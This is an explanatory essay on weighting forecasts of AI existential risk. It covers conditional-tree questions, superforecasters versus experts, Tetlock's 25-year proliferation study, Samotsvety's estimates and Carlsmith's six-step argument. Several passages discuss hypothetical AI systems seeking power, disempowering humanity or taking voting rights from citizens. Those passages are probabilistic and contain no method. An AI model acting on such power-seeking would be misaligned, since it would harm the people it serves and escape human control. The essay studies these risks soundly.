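Perhaps the participants didn't think of the best questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to find them. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, then which plausible earlier events would change that estimate a lot. Most interviews produced a path of increasingly strong warning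 signs, one for each of several dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. A diagram of such a path, with a probability on each branch, is called a conditional tree.

Interviewees could win $1,000 if their interview led to one of the most valuable questions. The researchers turned their suggestions into 75 questions with precise resolution rules. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how its outcome would change their view of extinction risk.

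McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The new questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was 11, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Nine of the 13 new questions were more informative than all ten popular ones.

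The most informative new question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would take important powers away from people, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. On average, the answer would give superforecasters 3.55% of the information they would get from knowing the long-run outcome for certain, compared with 0.28% for the most informative popular question, which asked about success in making highly advanced AI safe. Choosing questions carefully can therefore make a large relative difference, but even a question many times more informative than the popular ones leaves nearly all the uncertainty in place.

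The popular questions were also a fairly weak benchmark. Websites attract users with questions that are interesting in themselves, and nobody had picked the popular ones for their relevance to extinction.

Eight raters are too few to give reliable averages. If one rater valued a question at 28% and the other seven valued it at 0%, the average would be about 3.5%, almost the same as the score of the best question for 2030. All eight were also relatively skeptical about AI risk, so worried experts might have ranked the questions differently. McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence of this. Superforecasters cared most about concrete harm caused by AI, while experts put more weight on whether researchers had made advanced AI pursue the goals people intend.

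Value of information is also limited because it measures what people *think* would change their minds, and adding more raters doesn't fix this. If a group misunderstands where the danger comes from, its members may give high values to events that have little to do with it and low values to real warning signs.

### Disagreements that 2030 won't settle

The two camps in the adversarial collaboration agreed on more than their risk estimates suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The two camps also gave similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, that AI would have some terrible effect in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human wellbeing.

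They disagreed much more about timing. The median probability of terrible effects before 2100 was 35% in the concerned camp and 7.6% among skeptics. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Skeptics thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would improve more slowly than software, and society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. If they are right about the pace, forecasters will learn little from events up to 2030 about a danger centuries away.

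Another disagreement was about which outcome needs explaining. Skeptics tended to list the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that would all have to go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent items, each with a 50% chance, the chance of all five happening is about 3%. The risk of extinction is then about 3% using the skeptics' list and 97% using the concerned participants' list. Forecasting the individual items more accurately won't help much if people can't agree on which list to use.

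The camps also trusted different people. Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for skeptics was whether the median XPT superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned camp, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median skeptic said the researchers' change of mind would make no difference to their own view. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated these changes of mind as signs of important new evidence, rather than planning simply to copy other people's opinions.

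Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project disagreed about how to interpret the skeptics' resistance. One suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory, because there are no historical examples of something that has never happened. Another agreed that this was probably why the concerned camp argued as it did, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade smart people with good predictive records is probably wrong too. The skeptics' records are some evidence for their view, but they come mostly from questions that resolved within months or a couple of years, so their weight depends on whether skill at that range extends to forecasts over decades.

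## Whether forecasting skill lasts over longer horizons, and how much weight it earns

XPT participants estimated the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100, a horizon about 260 times as long as the superforecasters' average in the tournament where they earned their records. Few researchers have scored forecasts made more than a few years ahead. In one of the longest tests, which covers 25 years, specialists had a clear advantage on one subject and none on another.

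### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to his study of expert judgment, Philip Tetlock asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible secessions and border changes. He chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well. After the last deadline passed, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

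Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Fifteen of them specialized in nuclear weapons and nine in borders and secession. The rest were highly educated generalists, whom Tetlock hadn't selected for forecasting ability.

| | Nuclear proliferation | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which a change happened within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Average Brier score of specialists (lower is better) | 0.034 | 0.097 |
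| Average Brier score of everyone else | 0.057 | 0.092 |

The specialists in nuclear weapons did much better than the generalists, and their advantage lasted. At 25 years their Brier score was about 0.05, while someone who predicted no change anywhere would have scored 0.12. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion paper, reports that when comparing a country that became a nuclear power within 25 years with one that didn't, specialists had given the first country the higher probability about 97% of the time, compared with 89% for generalists.

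On borders, specialists and generalists scored about the same, and error grew 2.5 times as fast with the length of the forecast as it did on nuclear proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that these differences arise because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has comparable principles for predicting secessions. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away, which someone who followed the existing weapons programs could work out. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

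However, the proliferation result rests on very few events. The five changes in the table involve only three countries, because Tetlock asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years. The horizons also overlap. Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests settled all three forecasts people made about it in 1997, so anyone who expected the tests got credit at 5, 10 and 25 years. The statistical tests treat these as separate observations, which makes the specialists' advantage look more certain than it is. But the specialists were also better on the three countries that did change, so their advantage doesn't come only from easy questions about countries like Sweden.

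This is some of the best evidence on question (b), whether people who are accurate in the short run are also accurate in the long run. It suggests that a group with an early advantage can keep it for decades. But it compares groups on two subjects, and doesn't track whether the individuals who were most accurate at five years were still the most accurate at 25 years.

### What the same people said about nuclear war

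In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The average answers were as follows:

| Within | Specialists in nuclear weapons | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used one by 2022, so the specialists have the better score so far. But the two groups gave nearly the same answers for 2047 and 2097, so knowing which group is more accurate hardly changes the estimate. In the XPT, too, accurate and inaccurate participants gave similar estimates of long-run risk.

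The two groups' forecasts would not have converged if both had assumed a constant yearly risk. Under that assumption, a risk of $p$ over 25 years becomes $1-(1-p)^4$ over 100 years. The specialists' 11% would grow to about 37%, close to the 40% they gave, but the generalists' 18% would grow to about 55%, well above their 42%. So the generalists either expected the yearly risk to fall or didn't add up the risk over time, which is a common mistake.

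The specialists also scored well partly because no war broke out. If one had broken out in the first ten years, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues warn that top forecasters will fall behind in this way whenever an unexpected disaster strikes that they had dismissed more firmly than other people.

Forecasting AI catastrophe by 2100 is very different from the forecasting tested in this study. Several countries had built nuclear weapons before 1988, so forecasters could study how that happens, but AI has never caused a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. The study also had dozens of questions, on subjects where change was uncommon but not extremely rare. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10%, so they rounded anything below 5% to zero. On that scale, the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI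 and the AI experts' 3% would both have been zero, so even perfect scores on Tetlock's questions couldn't show which of the two to believe.

### AI questions over one and two years

Forecasts about AI have been tested over much shorter horizons. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament of 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the 69 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023. He found no strong evidence that the site's combined forecasts were less accurate over horizons of about two years than over horizons of less than one.

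But the forecasts weren't good over either horizon, so they had little accuracy to lose over the longer one. Prieto used a logarithmic score, where higher is better and treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely earns zero. The forecasts averaged 0.70, barely better than guessing, compared with 2.17 for all the numerical questions that had resolved on Metaculus.

The estimate is also imprecise. Prieto's 95% interval for the effect of each additional unit of time runs from −0.002 to +0.002. If the unit is a day, the data are compatible with a loss of 0.73 per year, which would eliminate the average score. Because he scored the site's combined forecast, his analysis can't show whether the same individuals stayed ahead.

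### Accurate forecasters who disagree about AI

Even if forecasting skill lasts for decades, it would be hard to use, because groups with good short-run records disagree about AI risk by a factor of ten.

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group that recruited mainly people with strong records on public forecasting sites. A few of its members are superforecasters. Samotsvety (2022) published estimates from eleven members. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, asked superforecasters to review a report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He gives their final answers, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023). The table compares both groups with the superforecasters in the XPT, using figures from Hadshar.

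| | Samotsvety | Good Judgment's superforecasters | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI | 32% within 20 years, 73% by 2100 | 40% by 2070 | 13% by 2070 |
| Chance of disaster if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 6% | 3% |
| Chance of disaster without assuming AGI | 25% by 2100 | 1% by 2070 | 2.13% by 2100 |

"Disaster" means something different in almost every cell. In the bottom row, Samotsvety estimated the chance of a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, provided no other catastrophe came first. Good Judgment's superforecasters estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and the XPT's estimated the chance of more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. These outcomes can occur separately, since an AI takeover might kill few people, and people might use AI to kill many without losing control of it. In the middle row, XPT superforecasters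 considered only extinction by 2200, while the other two groups included other permanent losses of humanity's potential.

Wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Samotsvety and Good Judgment's superforecasters both estimated the chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, and one answer was six times the other. (Samotsvety's question had no end date and covered every way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so some difference is reasonable.)

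The table also shows that Samotsvety and the XPT superforecasters, who used almost the same definition of AGI, disagree more about the risk of disaster given AGI than about when AGI will arrive. If Samotsvety's forecasts are consistent, its probability of AGI by 2070 is between 32% and 73%, which is 2.5 to 5.6 times the XPT superforecasters' 13%. Its probability of disaster given AGI is about 13 times theirs. Finding out when AGI arrives would therefore not resolve much of the disagreement.

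Samotsvety's estimate also depends on who joined the group. Some members came in through social connections, which gave the group closer ties to effective altruism than it would otherwise have had. The five members who weren't heavily involved in that movement before joining gave a 14% chance of takeover rather than 25%. That is substantially lower, but still far above either superforecaster group's estimate for its own version of disaster. Individual members' estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so a reader who trusts Samotsvety is still left with a wide range of estimates.

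Part of this disagreement will be testable soon. Hadshar reports that in January 2023 Samotsvety gave a 31% chance that an AI system would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030. The XPT superforecasters gave about a 5% chance that a system able to pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests would arrive before 2035. If such a system appears by 2030, the odds shift toward Samotsvety's view of AI timelines by at least six to one. If not, they shift toward the superforecasters' view by about 1.4 to one. These ratios are rough because the two definitions differ.

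### Trusting a general record

One position is that a record of accuracy across many subjects is the best credential available. Tetlock and colleagues call people Meliorists if they think long-run forecasting is sometimes possible and that past accuracy can help identify who will do it well. Meliorists argue that giving top forecasters no extra weight requires certainty that some break with the past has made their records worthless, and that people who are that certain tend to forecast badly. Short-run tournaments also provide practical support. The Long Now Foundation (2015), summarizing a talk by Tetlock, reports that giving extra weight to the best individuals helped his team win.

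Giving a good forecasting record some weight seems reasonable, but using it to prefer superforecasters to AI specialists is harder to justify. A reader commenting on the forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* points out that the main study behind the claim that superforecasters beat experts combined the two groups' forecasts differently. It used the Good Judgment Project's own algorithm for the superforecasters and a prediction market with little trading for the experts. When both groups used markets, they performed about equally well.

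General records are also of little use for judging how someone handles very small probabilities, partly because of how tournaments score forecasts. Suppose a disaster happens after one person gave it a 5% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.90 and 0.998. A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would be 3.0 for the first person and 6.9 for the second. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for this kind of risk. It would make it easier to identify people who dismiss disasters too easily, but only after some disasters had happened.

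### Preferring a record on AI

Another view is that accuracy on AI questions should count for more than general accuracy. Eli Lifland, a co-founder of Samotsvety who wrote up its forecasts, comes close to it. In the Samotsvety post, he gives the most weight to people with good judgment who have spent a lot of time forecasting AI risk, such as Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, followed by the combined forecasts of Samotsvety and then of superforecasters. He is least sure where to rank AI specialists who have good judgment but haven't thought much about the risk. He gives little weight to general surveys of AI researchers or to Metaculus, where he guesses that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting AI have put in as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report.

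Lifland admits he is biased about Samotsvety, and his ranking gives more weight to time and judgment than to a scored record. Still, the proliferation study supports the basic idea, since people who knew the subject had an advantage that lasted 25 years. In the XPT, too, the AI experts came closer than the superforecasters on AI benchmarks. Prieto adds a little evidence from an earlier set of Metaculus questions, where a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions. The average in the later tournament was 0.70, though the earlier questions may have been easier.

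The trouble is that forecasting what AI can do is different from forecasting the harm it will cause. Carlsmith's report divides the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it:

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 80% |
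| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great harm, such as $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

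Multiplying the probabilities of the first three steps gives 21% for Carlsmith and 42% for the superforecasters, who thought it more likely that people would be able to build such systems, want to, and struggle to make them safe. Multiplying the last three gives 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, so here Carlsmith's estimate is fifty times higher. Someone who predicted every AI benchmark perfectly for ten years would provide evidence mainly about the first step, but the two sides disagree mostly about the last three.

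(The superforecasters' six numbers multiply to about 0.2%, but their direct estimate was 1%. Medians for separate steps don't have to multiply to the median for the whole, so this isn't necessarily an error. It does mean that the method of combining their answers can change the result fivefold.)

A forecaster's record on AI questions would be more relevant if the questions were about harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the skeptics' strongest cruxes tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully, while the concerned group's tended to be about whether researchers can get AI to pursue the goals people intend. Skill at predicting benchmarks may not carry over to these topics. Even within the Metaculus tournament, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated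 growth in computing power and the number of research papers.

### Famous hits and confident misses

Few people have a long scored record on AI, so arguments about whom to trust on what happens next often rely on a handful of well-known correct predictions, such as that neural networks would work or that making language models larger would make them much better. Judging people this way selects for lucky forecasters as well as skilled ones. If 1,000 people each make five predictions that each have a 10% chance of coming true, about nine of them will get at least three right by luck, and those nine will be the ones everybody has heard of.

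Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes the same problem in debates about long-range forecasting generally. Supporters list old forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list failures. Open Philanthropy finds that scoring all the old forecasts is often impossible, because many are too vague to judge or the information needed to check them isn't available.

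Famous failed predictions have the same weakness, but there is a case for taking them more seriously. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argues against deferring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk who has put the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone at virtually 100%. Garfinkel's examples include Yudkowsky's predictions that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that his team would be able to build AGI before 2010. These failures are meant to show that Yudkowsky has been very confident and wrong before, which is a reason to doubt him when he is nearly certain, even if he isn't usually wrong.

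Garfinkel himself calls the examples cherry-picked, which matters because a single failed prediction means little without knowing how many predictions the person made. Someone who makes a hundred predictions with 99% confidence should expect to get one wrong. But several failures out of a few such predictions would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

A forecaster's track record can show that their probabilities are too extreme without showing what they should be. One common correction is to halve the logarithm of the odds, which pulls every forecast toward 50%. It would turn 99% into about 91%, and an overconfident skeptic's 0.1% chance of catastrophe into about 3%. If the correction ought to pull forecasts toward the usual frequency of such events instead, someone has to estimate that frequency, which for AI catastrophe is what the forecasters disagree about. Overconfidence is therefore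 a good reason to distrust near-certainty on either side, but it doesn't favor a particular estimate in between.

### Judging the arguments instead

Carlsmith changed his mind only slightly in response to the superforecasters. The arguments in their reviews didn't move him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers on long-run questions, where they have less of a track record, if he didn't find their reasons persuasive. He also already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did, so the result didn't surprise him much.

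His view is appealing when the question is unprecedented. An argument about how AI systems might come to seek power can be right or wrong regardless of how well its author predicts elections. The last of Carlsmith's six steps is also partly an ethical question, and there is no reason to expect a forecasting record to help with that.

But Carlsmith gives two good reasons not to ignore the superforecasters' estimates. If higher estimates would have made him more worried, then lower ones should make him at least somewhat less worried. He also suspects that much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give considerations that both sides already know about. Good forecasters may have the most advantage here, but this weighting is hard to argue about in writing, so a superforecaster could have sound judgment and still write an unconvincing review.

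How much weight the superforecasters' numbers deserve depends on how hard they thought about the question. An XPT participant who commented on Carlsmith's post said that most superforecasters in the tournament hadn't engaged with the arguments in any depth, and that hardly anyone in their own subgroup argued. That's one person's impression, but participants did have to split their time between AI and many other questions.

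People tend to find arguments for their existing views persuasive, and someone who judges the arguments directly and sets aside every track record has no outside check on this. It seems better to use the arguments to decide which track records are relevant, as with Carlsmith's six steps, than to rely on only one of them.

### No tested basis for weights

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues take the most skeptical position in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the research organization RAND. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody has a record of predicting it. Although AI researchers know the technology and superforecasters know how to forecast, they conclude that there is "no empirical basis for weighting them". They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier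 predictions that had failed.

They are right on the narrow point that nobody has shown that any kind of track record predicts accuracy about AGI or AI catastrophe, and the proliferation study is too small and too different to show it. But there is now some evidence about who forecasts AI accurately over a year or two, including how different groups have done since 2025, and it should get at least some weight on questions about the next few years.

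Equal weights aren't neutral either, even if there is no basis for choosing other weights. They depend on whether each person or each group counts equally, and neither choice is based on accuracy. In the XPT, 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts estimated the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100. Counting every person equally gives the superforecasters 75% of the total weight, because the organizers recruited more of them who were willing to answer. Counting the two groups equally gives them 50%.

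To avoid this choice, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as defense planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on its probability. This works well for cheap precautions that make sense whether the risk is 1% or 25%. It helps less with expensive ones, such as slowing AI development, because whether they are worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the risk.

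A single combined forecast depends on the averaging method as well as the weights. Samotsvety's 25% and the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% don't answer quite the same question, but suppose they did. Combining them with equal weights by the geometric mean of the odds, the method Samotsvety uses for its own members, gives 7.8%. Giving Samotsvety twice the weight raises the result to 11.8%, and giving the superforecasters twice the weight lowers it to 5.1%. A plain average of the two probabilities, with equal weights, gives 13.6%, which is a larger change than doubling Samotsvety's weight.
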